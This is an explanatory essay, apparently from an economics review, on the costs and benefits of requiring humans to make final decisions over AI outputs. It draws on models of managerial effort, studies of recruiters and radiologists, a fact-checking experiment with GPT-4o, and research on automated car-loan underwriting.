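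In their model, a firm has to choose among several options. One is best for the firm, another is best for its manager, and some are so bad that a blind choice would be worse than doing nothing. The manager can make an effort to find out which is which. The AI sometimes finds out too, at no extra cost, and then favours the firm's best option. Whoever has the final say picks their own favourite if they know it, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion.

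A manager works harder to gather information when they have the final say, because what they learn always matters then. It lets them choose the option they prefer over the one the firm prefers. When the AI has the final say, what the manager learns matters only if the AI has found nothing. Giving the manager the final say therefore gets the firm more information, but the firm sometimes ends up with the manager's preferred option when it could have had its own.

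Let E be the probability that the AI finds out, and let α be the value to the firm of the manager's favourite as a fraction of the firm's best option. The manager finds out with probability e_H when in charge and e_AI when the AI is in charge. As a share of the best possible, the firm's results are:

manager last: e_H α + (1 − e_H) E

AI last: E + (1 − E) e_AI α

The manager should therefore stay last when e_H(α − E) is greater than e_AI α(1 − E). If E is at least as large as α, this condition can't hold, and the AI should decide no matter how hard the manager would work.

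The table below uses invented values. The manager's favourite is worth 90% as much to the firm as the firm's favourite. The manager gains 0.6 from their own favourite and 0.3 from the firm's, and finding out with probability e lowers their payoff by e²/2.

| AI finds out | Manager finds out, if in charge | Manager finds out, if AI in charge | Firm's result, manager last | Firm's result, AI last |
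|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 68.0 | 63.5 |
| 80% | 36% | 12% | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| 95% | 31.5% | 3% | 93.4 | 95.1 |

In the first row, if the manager had worked as hard under the AI as when in charge, AI-last would have given about 70, compared with 68 for manager-last. The AI makes better decisions with any given amount of information, but in this row the firm loses more from the manager's reduced effort than it gains from those better decisions. By the last row, the AI needs help so rarely that the manager's effort hardly matters, and the firm loses 1.7 points by requiring the manager to decide last.

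If the manager values every option as the firm does, the manager works equally hard in both positions and the two orders work equally well, as the copying argument implies. In this model, authority motivates people only because their preferences differ from the firm's. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey applied this to a hiring manager who prefers people like themselves. The firm can let an unbiased AI overrule the manager, but the manager may then stop looking for good candidates.

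The model isn't based on data, and it leaves out bonuses and other ways to pay for vigilance. It fits a manager who searches for options better than it fits an officer who checks finished files and has little personal stake in them. It also implies that having the final say motivates the manager less as the AI improves. Because the manager's effort falls, a firm can sometimes do better with a less reliable AI.

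### Did recruiters stop trying when the AI was good?

Dell'Acqua tested that last prediction in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and asked them to judge mathematical ability alone. The résumés came from an international survey that had measured respondents' skills, so he could score every decision. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had.

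His explanation is that people check only when the AI leaves enough doubt to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a check always reveals the truth, and a recruiter checks only if the chance of error is at least 10%. If the AI's answer has an 11% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks it and makes the right decision. If a better AI cuts that chance to 9%, the recruiter accepts its answer without checking, and 9% of such decisions are wrong.

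Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on the résumés, followed the AI less automatically and judged more accurately than those with the good AI. More experienced recruiters drove these effects. But the differences in accuracy were small. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the paper's regression results that recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the good one. The difference was clearer in a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only just statistically significant. Collins also noted that the good AI came with warmer wording as well as a higher accuracy figure, so either could have affected the recruiters.

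The good AI alone was right about 85% of the time, so recruiters who used it did roughly 11 percentage points worse than if they had accepted all its recommendations. Low effort alone can't explain that gap, because a recruiter who made no effort would accept every recommendation and score 85%. The recruiters must have overruled the AI often and badly, which is a failure of the second premise, correct weighting. Recruiters who used the weaker AI, which was right about 75% of the time, did no better or worse than that AI alone.

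The recruiters had no interviews or other private information, so it was hard for them to add value. The experiment supports the claim that people try less as AI gets better. But because every recruiter had the final say, it doesn't test whether they would have tried even less if the AI had decided last.

### When the second builds on the first

So far, both parties have judged the same case, but on longer tasks the second may instead continue from where the first stopped. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulated this and got the best results when a strong human went first and the AI followed. On average, this order beat even the best result of the opposite order.

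In the simulation, each agent makes a series of decisions, each either adequate or inadequate. The first few are coin flips. After that, a decision is adequate if a weighted average of the recent ones is at least one half. The simulated human gives newer decisions more weight, while the AI weights them equally. After two adequate decisions and then two inadequate ones, the human's average is 0.3, so the next decision is inadequate, while the AI's average is 0.5, so its next decision is adequate. Good and bad runs therefore tend to persist, and an AI that builds on the human's decisions continues whichever run the human began. When the human's run was poor, an AI that ignored it and chose at random did better than one that built on it.

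This resembles work in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as an analysis that goes well because an expert framed the question well. It has little to do with the final decision as defined here, because the second agent never reviews or reverses the first agent's work, and neither has information the other lacks. The joint score is the average of the two agents' separate results. A human counts as "strong" if their run happened to go well. That run makes up half the score, so selecting such cases probably explains part of the advantage.

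Sen and Jakkaraju also tested the idea on 33,860 corporate takeovers, predicting how share prices would react to the announcement. In the expert-first version, theory supplied a short list of variables and an algorithm refined the model. In the machine-first version, the algorithm searched every variable and a statistical filter then chose among them. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted later deals better than their machine-first counterparts, but only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, and no model beat guessing the past average. The filter stood in for a manager who picks from the machine's output, so no person made the final decision in either version.

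## What human checking costs in time and pay

When a job has several steps, the working time that human decisions take depends on whether the person decides only at the end or after every step.

### One check or ten

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps, each of which a person can do by hand or hand over to an AI. When the AI does several steps in a row, it feeds each result into the next step and a person checks only the last output. The researchers call such a run an AI chain. If the output fails the check, the AI repeats the whole run. The average human time for a chain of k steps is:

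human time = time for one check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k)

Each q is the probability that the AI succeeds at that step. A chain that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, and a person has to check each one.

Suppose a loan application takes ten steps, from reading the payslips to drafting the offer. A human check takes five minutes and is always right, and the AI's runs cost nothing. After a failed check, the AI redoes every step since the last check it passed. The table shows the average minutes of human time per finished application.

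| AI's success rate at each step | One check at the end | A check after every step | Best spacing of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 177 | 71 | 50 |
| 80% | 47 | 63 | 31 |
| 90% | 14 | 56 | 14 |
| 98% | 6 | 51 | 6 |
| 100% | 5 | 50 | 5 |

When each step succeeds 98% of the time, the full run succeeds 82% of the time, and checking once at the end takes about 6 minutes per finished application, compared with 51 minutes for checking every step. When each step succeeds 70% of the time, the full run succeeds less than 3% of the time, and checking every step is much quicker than checking once at the end. The two methods take the same time when each step succeeds about 77% of the time.

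Even when the AI succeeds at each step only 70% of the time, the bank does best by checking after every two or three steps. Replacing two neighbouring checks with one saves time whenever the AI's success rate per step is above 50%. A rule that a person must approve every step requires ten checks and keeps the bank from gaining much as the AI improves. As the success rate rises from 90% to 100%, the time for step-by-step approval falls only from 56 minutes to 50.

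A person who checks the work only once, at the end, still makes the final decision. If a rule covered only finished applications, a bank would therefore keep all the time it saves by chaining steps together.

These figures assume the final check takes five minutes regardless of the chain's length. Demirer and colleagues note that checking time could grow with the chain, and that chaining would still be worthwhile if each added step lengthened the check by less time than the step would take on its own. At a 98% success rate, the single check is quicker than ten separate ones unless it takes more than about 42 minutes.

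Real checks also miss errors. If every check missed one error in ten, about 2.2% of finished applications would contain an error with one final check and 2.0% with ten checks, so the extra 45 minutes would improve accuracy very little. But this assumes an officer can find an early error as easily at the end as when it happened, and a misread income that is easy to spot beside the payslip is much harder to spot in a finished offer.

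### Doing a step or approving it

Demirer and colleagues give an example in which it matters a great deal whether a person must do a step or only approve it. It has three steps, with times in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

The cheapest arrangement is for the AI to do all three steps, with one check at the end, at a cost of 15.6 units. If the second step is considered alone, the person should do it, because checking the AI's repeated attempts would take 11.7 units.

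If a rule required a person to do the second step by hand, the total would rise to 35.4, because the chain would break and the person would have to do the expensive first step too. If the rule required a person only to approve the AI's work on that step, the formula gives a total of 16.7, because the AI could still chain the first two steps.

### Evidence from workflows and from a clinic

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two datasets. The first was O*NET, a US database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. An index of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude showed which tasks people used AI for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply it. The second contained 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, in an order practitioners had documented. The researchers gave each step the AI labels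 of the most similar O*NET task.

In both O*NET and the business processes, tasks done with AI sat next to each other more often than in 1,000 random rearrangements. Unbroken runs of these tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in O*NET and 1.16 steps in the business processes. An O*NET task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was, after adjusting for differences between occupations or types of task. Tasks two places away made no clear difference.

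The model also predicts that firms will use AI less where the steps suited to AI are scattered. The researchers found this pattern in the business processes but could not detect it in O*NET.

These results are reported as associations, not causal effects. The labels don't record where a person checked the output, so AI work may cluster because neighbouring tasks are alike. More than half the runs were only one task long, which suggests that step-by-step approval would have broken few chains at the time of those conversations.

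None of these data measure the time people spend checking, but a breast cancer screening trial called MASAI comes closer. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes the trial, in which two radiologists read every examination in the comparison group. In the other group, an AI helped decide whether each examination needed one reading or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. In the first results, the AI-supported group had 44.3% less screen-reading work and a similar rate of cancer detection. A 2026 follow-up found that AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms.

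Cutting readings by 44.3% from two per examination leaves about 1.1, so dropping more second readings would save little. Any large further saving would require leaving some examinations unread by a radiologist, which the trial did not test. The trial also did not measure reading time, and a reading with AI support may take more or less time than one without.

### Why attention costs more as the AI improves

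Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, asked what a firm must pay to have a person check an AI's work carefully every time. They found that keeping the person attentive costs more as the AI's errors become rarer, and they call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe the mechanism and prove a more general version. A worker sees the AI's answer and chooses how hard to check it. The firm can't observe this effort, so it pays for correct results. But a worker who accepts every answer unchecked is also usually correct. Checking raises the worker's expected pay only in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

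Suppose a careful check always catches an error, and a loan officer values the effort it takes at $2. As in the earlier example, a wrong decision costs the bank $2,000. The bank pays the officer a bonus for each correct decision. Checking is worth the officer's while only if the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate is at least $2.

| AI's error rate | Value of a check to the bank | Bonus needed per correct decision |
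|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $20 |
| 3% | $60 | $67 |
| 1% | $20 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2 | $2,000 |

At a 1% error rate, a check takes $2 worth of effort and saves the bank $20 on average, so it is worth making. But the bank would have to pay the officer $200 for it, mostly as a reward for decisions the AI got right. Below an error rate of about 3.2%, this bank would do better to drop the officer or accept careless checking.

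Yin and colleagues prove that with linear schemes such as this one, pay must rise at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate. Nonlinear schemes, such as a prize for a perfect month, may slow the rise. But under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, the cost grows without limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI is usually right in those cases too.

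The paradox depends on two assumptions. The first is that pay can't fall below zero. If a bank could fine officers $200 for each missed error, it would need to pay them only about $2 a file, though few officers would accept such terms. The second is that officers aren't motivated by professional pride, fear of dismissal or having the final say, which Athey and colleagues argued can increase effort. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort when the AI was good, which suggests that such motives aren't always enough.

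The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a firm may respond to the paradox by delaying adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. All three can be worse than careful human checking would be if it were cheap.

Yin and colleagues propose that firms deliberately give workers a wrong AI answer in a small share of cases and pay a bonus for each one they catch. If the bank planted errors in 5% of files and paid $40 per catch, checking would earn an officer $2 a file on average, however rare the AI's real errors became. The officer must not be able to recognise the planted files, so the researchers suggest reusing the AI's real mistakes. The bank would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a customer. The researchers tested the scheme in simulations that used a formula to represent workers'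 behaviour.

An AI with predictable weaknesses is also cheaper to oversee. Suppose the AI gets 1% of files wrong, but all the errors are in a tenth of the files that officers can recognise, such as applications from the self-employed. The error rate within that group is 10%, so the bank needs a bonus of $20 on those files instead of $200 on all of them. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task "an incredibly powerful skill". If a person must decide every case, the firm can't use that skill to save time.

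### When better AI means more managers

Checking can also change whom a firm hires. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which workers solve the problems they know how to and take the rest to managers, who can solve anything. Generative AI lets workers solve some of the harder problems themselves, but it sometimes hallucinates.

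In the model, if nobody has to review the AI's output, fewer hallucinations always increase the need for managers. The firm responds to a more reliable AI by hiring workers who know less and cost less. Those workers meet more problems that neither they nor the AI can solve, and they take these to managers.

Results differ if managers must review everything workers produce with AI. The table shows results calculated from the model's formulas, using wages and times from one of the paper's illustrations and assuming that the AI can attempt half the problems beyond a worker's knowledge. Reviewing an answer takes a manager a third as long as helping a worker solve the problem. The table shows profit as a percentage of the value the firm would produce without errors.

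| AI's error rate | Managers per 100 workers, no review | Managers per 100 workers, full review | Profit, no review | Profit, full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 27 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 26 | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| 2% | 21 | 25 | 52.5 | 48.6 |

Without AI, the same firm would have 27 managers per 100 workers and a profit of 41.9. Review raises profit when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but not when it is wrong 10% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, compulsory review costs the firm 3.9 points of profit, even though the managers catch every mistake.

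The loss is larger if review is slow. Xu and colleagues show that a firm required to review everything should adopt AI only if reviewing an answer, and fixing it when it is wrong, takes a manager less time on average than helping the worker directly. If review took as long as helping, the firm in the table would give up AI, and at a 2% error rate its profit would fall from 52.5 to 41.9.

These results come from a model with no data on real firms, and they apply to a firm that has had time to change whom it hires. They also leave out any increase in the number of cases each worker can handle with AI. When Xu and colleagues add this effect, the firm moves towards fewer, more knowledgeable workers who need less help from managers.

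### Review as an investment, and when to stop

A check can be worth more than the error it catches, because the reviewer gains practice and the firm can use the correction to improve the AI. Heydari simulates a workflow in which each case passes only if three AI systems all get their parts right. In each of 30 periods, four cases produce twelve outputs, and a specialist has time to review one output.

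Each AI starts with a 40% error rate, and each specialist initially catches 40% of the errors they review. Each review has a 25% chance of raising the specialist's skill one level, up to a 90% catch rate. Each successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI, whose error rate can fall to 25% and then to 10%. One review costs as much as a twelfth of a completed case.

The first review adds an average of 0.058 completed cases but costs the equivalent of 0.083, so it loses money on the current case. But the later gains are large. With the best allocation of reviews, the workflow completes the equivalent of 29.2 cases after review costs, counting later cases slightly less than earlier ones. Heydari's formula gives about 17.3 with no review.

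Heydari found that a simple rule does almost exactly as well as the best allocation:

1. Review the part where the AI is least accurate.
2. If several are equally inaccurate, choose the one whose specialist is best at correcting errors.
3. Stop once every AI has reached its highest accuracy. In the final period, review only if the expected correction is worth more than the review costs.

Following this rule completes 10.85% more cases, after costs, than assigning reviews to the three parts at random. Once the AIs have stopped improving, even the best specialist's review adds only 0.073 completed cases, which is less than it costs. Reviewing is worth its cost while the AIs are improving, but a firm required to continue after that would take a small, continuing loss.

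A firm can get these gains without having a person decide every case, because they came from reviewing at most one output in twelve. But the firm needs a way to use corrections to improve the AI, which a bank that buys a fixed model may not have. Heydari also assumes that specialists never forget what they have learned. If their skills faded without practice, and the bank still needed them for cases the AI couldn't handle, it might have reason to continue some reviews after the AI stopped improving.

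## A fact-checking experiment with and without human final decisions

A model can show how requiring human decisions might make a firm less accurate or slower, but measuring the size of the loss requires data. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, came close to measuring the efficiency loss directly. They had members of the public judge whether statements were true or false with advice from an AI fact-checker. They then looked for the best arrangement when the AI could decide some statements alone, and again when people had to make every decision. The figures below come from the August 2026 version of the paper.

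### Comparing the person with the AI, case by case

For each statement, the AI gave a probability, x, that the statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities against the known answers, so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true. If x is 81%, the AI on its own would call the statement true and be right 81% of the time, and if x is 24%, it would call the statement false and be right 76% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.

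*V(x)* is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. The table compares the two at four values of x, using estimates of V(x) from the experiment's first stage.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right, if it decides | Person right, after seeing the AI's probability | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
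| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The two are equally accurate at about 33% and 69%. Between those values the person should decide, and outside them the AI should.

The copying argument implies that a person who gave the AI's probability its proper weight would have an accuracy of at least max(x, 1 − x). Where V(x) is lower than this, people must be giving the AI too little weight, which is called *under-response*.

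V(x) also shows how much to tell the people who decide. A firm could show them the AI's exact probability, a vaguer signal or nothing. Suppose the AI rates half of a batch of statements at 24% and half at 81%. People who see those ratings are right about 73% of the first half and 79% of the second, or 76% overall. If they see only the average rating, 52.5%, for every statement, they will be right about 63% of the time. The estimated V(x) curve bends upwards over almost its whole length, so people do best when they see the AI's exact probability. The loss of effort that Athey and colleagues and Dell'Acqua described was too small here to make a vaguer signal better.

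These predictions rest on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or how the firm chose which cases to send them. If that is true, a firm can measure V(x) once and predict the results of arrangements it has never tried.

### The design

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia text and tables. Annotators wrote the claims, and other annotators checked them. After the researchers removed unsuitable statements, 41,969 remained, of which 65% were true. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, fact-checked the statements without internet access. Participants could look things up, and each screen linked to a Google search on the statement's subject.

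The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and roughly matched the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification. More accurate probability estimates also gave them a better chance of winning $20. After each statement they learned the right answer.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability every time. They classified 73.5% of the 45,030 cases correctly, while the AI alone would have classified 73.3% correctly. The totals are close because people did better than the AI on the uncertain statements and worse on the others. A firm could therefore do better than either alone by sorting the statements by x, then leaving the uncertain ones to people and the rest to the AI.

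The totals also give a rough quality score for these participants of about 2.7, much lower than the 10 and 20 in the invented examples above. The participants corrected about as many of the AI's wrong decisions as they changed right ones to wrong. Since the AI was right 2.7 times as often as it was wrong, their correction rate must have been about 2.7 times their new-error rate.

The second stage, in September 2024, tested whether V(x) could predict the results of new arrangements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024) had publicly registered the five policies and their cut-offs in August. Two thousand new participants each judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

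### What the human-decides rule cost

The table gives the results of the second stage, with full automation added for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
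| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide everything, with a three-level signal from the AI | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

According to V(x), the first row had been the best policy overall and the fifth the best one in which people make every decision. Their accuracy differs by 2.6 percentage points, so requiring human decisions led to 26 more errors and almost seven more hours of work per 1,000 statements. The difference in time is proportionally much larger, because selective automation cut human time by more than half.

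Selective automation beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people still contributed something. A firm that removed them altogether would lose more than half of what it gained by no longer requiring a human to make the final decision.

Advice from the AI improved results by about 3.5 points when people had to decide every case, but by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. Once the AI has handled the easy cases, its advice helps people little with the rest. A firm that must leave every decision to a human therefore needs the advice, while a firm free to automate could do nearly as well by dividing the cases between people and the AI, without building a system for them to work together.

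The 2.6-point estimate is approximate. The 74.9% is partly based on accuracy for the automated cases, which the researchers calculated from the AI's calibrated probabilities. The loss predicted from the first-stage data was smaller, at 1.7 points, mainly because the first group of participants was slightly more accurate when using the AI.

The loss also depends on which human-decides policy is treated as the best. With the three-level signal, it is 2.4 points. Each participant went through all five policies, so the researchers also repeated the comparison using only each person's first policy. In that smaller sample, people with the three-level signal scored 74.3% and selective automation scored 75.2%. The loss was only 0.9 points, with a margin of error of nearly two points, so the result is consistent with both no loss and the main estimate. People who saw the exact probability scored 72.1%,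 about as badly as in the full sample.

### If a machine combined the two judgements

Selective automation never lets the AI reverse a person's decision, so the 2.6 points do not measure the effect of who decides last. Another calculation in the paper comes closer to measuring it. Agarwal and colleagues took the probabilities that participants reported when they decided every case with the AI's exact advice, and fitted a statistical rule that combined each report with the AI's probability to classify as accurately as possible. The rule was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the same people's own decisions across both stages.

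The person and the AI had contributed the same information in both cases, so the 2-point gap comes from who turned that information into a final decision. The gap accounts for 7.7% of the participants' errors.

The comparison differs from a real AI-last arrangement in two ways. First, the participants reported after seeing the AI's probability, so their reports already mixed its information with their own, and they may have searched less than they would have without it. Second, they had no reason to report strategically, because they were paid for accuracy and did not know that a rule would later reprocess their answers. A loan officer who knew that the AI could overrule them might report 95% when they believed 70%, to get a favoured applicant approved. The researchers gave this risk as a reason for not testing such a system.

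In the original plan for the study, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a benchmark closer to AI-last, which would combine the AI's probability with reports from people who had not seen that probability. A later calculation in the 2026 paper uses those unaided reports to estimate what each participant knew independently of the AI, after allowing for the effort they made when they had its advice. Combining that knowledge correctly with the AI's probability would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points, close to the first estimate.

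The combining rule was hardly better than selective automation (75.3% against 74.9%) because it almost always followed the AI when the AI was confident and the person when the AI was unsure. In this task, a firm could therefore get nearly all the benefit of AI-last by deciding in advance when to rely on each, and it would need no human judgement on more than half of the statements.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar estimate in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, using data from an earlier experiment called ChatBench. Online workers in that experiment answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and gave a final one. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and workers who had seen its answer were right 85.1% of the time. Kong, Lyu and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the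 AI's answer and the worker's unaided answer when the two differed. The rule raised accuracy to 87.7%, which was 2.6 points better than the workers but no better than the AI alone.

That rule estimated the AI's reliability on each question from the share of repeated attempts in which the AI had answered it correctly, which a firm would not know. Even so, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers when the AI was Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the AI's answer and spot poor reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. A firm that lets a machine make the final decision can lose information too, if it reduces what the person noticed to a confidence score.

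### Why people didn't follow a confident AI

People can under-respond to an AI because they underestimate it or because they overestimate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues distinguished these causes by comparing how far participants moved their estimates in response to each source of information with how far they should have moved them.

In a simple version of this calculation, a person adds up the evidence from both sources in log odds. If the two sources are independent, each should have a weight of 1. The participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6.

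For example, suppose that true and false statements are equally common. The AI's evidence makes a statement three times as likely to be true as false, and something a participant finds online makes it twice as likely to be false as true. Together, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of true. The participants' weights reduce the AI's factor from 3 to 2.4 and increase the participant's own factor from 2 to 3, so the participant calls the statement false.

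The participants' stated probabilities show the same overconfidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of the 2.2 that perfect weighting would add. Correcting the participants' low opinion of the AI would add only 0.1 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. If the estimates are right, telling staff how good the AI is would help little, and a firm would do better to show them how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

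*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the same problem in lie detection. In the study, 373 people judged whether written accounts, such as a description of a car accident, were truthful. They saw ratings from a fictitious AI, which for some participants were right 89% of the time. The AI's ratings scored 0.90 for separating truths from lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the participants' final ratings scored only 0.76. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its ratings. Participants also departed further when the AI rated an account as a lie than when it rated one as truthful, perhaps because people are reluctant to call someone a liar.

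A firm that has to let people decide might try to offset their under-response to the AI by exaggerating its confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took the inflated numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted if the firm showed the true figures, because the exaggeration would hide useful differences between cases.

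Reduced effort played a small part. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. But seeing the AI's probability cut the average time per statement by less than four seconds. Participants' own information became noticeably worse only for statements that the AI rated below 25%. The chance that this information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points for those statements, compared with 0.1 points over all statements. Dell'Acqua found a much larger drop in effort among recruiters, so this result may not hold in other kinds of work.

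### What changes with a better AI

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers estimated the effect of a better AI. They didn't need to recruit anyone new, because V(x) describes how people respond to a given probability. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and applied the first-stage V(x) to its probabilities.

| AI fact-checker | AI decides everything | People decide everything, with advice | Best policy | Share of cases left to people | Cost of requiring human decisions |
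|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% | 3.7 points |

The GPT-4o row uses the same method and statements as the Sol row, so it is a better baseline for Sol than the 2.6 points measured in the second stage. The estimated loss from requiring human decisions more than doubles, from 1.6 points with GPT-4o to 3.7 with Sol. The resulting percentage increase in errors grows even faster, from about 7% to about 28%.

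When people make the final decision, they improve on GPT-4o's decisions by 0.8 points but make Sol's worse by 3.4 points. Zhong's model predicts this reversal when an AI improves and the people reviewing its work do not.

The best policy with Sol still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but they improve accuracy very little. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so the person is only slightly more likely than Sol to be right. If people took as long over each one as they did in the second stage, they would work for about 1.7 hours per 1,000 statements to prevent three or four errors. Many firms would not find that worth organising. Having people decide all 1,000 would take more than 12 hours and cause 34 more errors than letting Sol decide alone.

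No participant worked with Sol, and the estimates assume that people would treat a rating of 95% the same way whichever AI it came from. People who watched an AI get nearly everything right might learn to overrule it less, which would reduce the loss. They might also stop looking things up, which would make their remaining overrides worse. The method's first-stage forecasts for the second stage were all within 1.6 points of the results, but they were for new ways of using the same AI.

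Sol may also have come across the FEVEROUS answers when it searched the web. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because Sol still got so many statements wrong. Without web search, where this problem doesn't arise, the loss was still 2.8 points.

### Lay participants, small stakes and known answers

The participants were members of the public who had practised on five statements, whereas firms that give a human the final decision usually employ people who know the work. But expertise may not remove the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier experiment with radiologists, by Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. The best solution was to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone,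 and few to a radiologist with AI help.

The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87, which is close to correct, but gave the AI's only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. A yes-or-no decision depends mostly on the ratio between the weights. By that measure, the radiologists were further from using the AI well than the fact-checkers, because they counted their own evidence more than three times as heavily as the AI's, while the fact-checkers counted theirs twice as heavily.

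The stakes were also low. A participant who answered wrongly lost 35 cents and slightly reduced their chance of winning $20. People with more at risk would probably search more carefully and so have better information of their own. But they might not become less overconfident, and they may be more reluctant to defer to the AI after working harder on a case. Staff in a firm may also care about things other than accuracy. For example, a loan officer who expects blame for approving a bad loan, but not for refusing a good one, has a reason to overrule the AI that the fact-checkers did not have.

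Another difference is that the participants had no soft information, meaning facts that are not in the AI's data, such as what a loan officer learns from an interview. They could search the web and GPT-4o could not, but that advantage disappeared once Sol could search too. With soft information, V(x) would be higher and a firm would leave more cases to people. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about jobs in which meeting the applicant matters.

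The task suited the experiment because every statement had a recorded answer, or label, but some labels are unreliable. The researchers checked 50 statements at random, disagreed with the label on three and could not settle another three. When they examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. If that small sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

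If wrong labels are scattered at random, they make the loss look too small, because they pull every policy's measured accuracy towards 50% and so shrink the differences between policies. With 6% of labels wrong, a true loss of about 3 points would be measured as 2.6. If the wrong labels were mainly on the hardest statements, where people and the AI often disagree, they could make the loss look too big or too small.

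The researchers also searched for the best way to show the AI's assessment, but they did not train participants to be less overconfident or vary their pay. A firm could do either while leaving the final decision to its staff, and this might bring them closer to the 75.3% that the combining rule achieved. The 2.6 points may therefore overstate the efficiency loss for this task with GPT-4o.

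## Loan decisions: human, machine, and human after machine

Studies of lending fill some of the gaps left by the fact-checking experiment, because they involve professionals, higher stakes and often soft information.

### Human or machine on two million applications

In 2013 a large US car lender introduced an automated system to approve loans and set their terms, which its human underwriters had done until then. It randomly assigned each application to the system or an underwriter, with equal odds. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about two million of these applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

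Loans made by human underwriters earned the lender a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers paid interest rates 0.44 points higher but were 1.6 points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. Most of the loans ran past the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. Among the nearly 19,000 loans whose terms ended in time, the machine's advantage was about the same, at 2.5 points.

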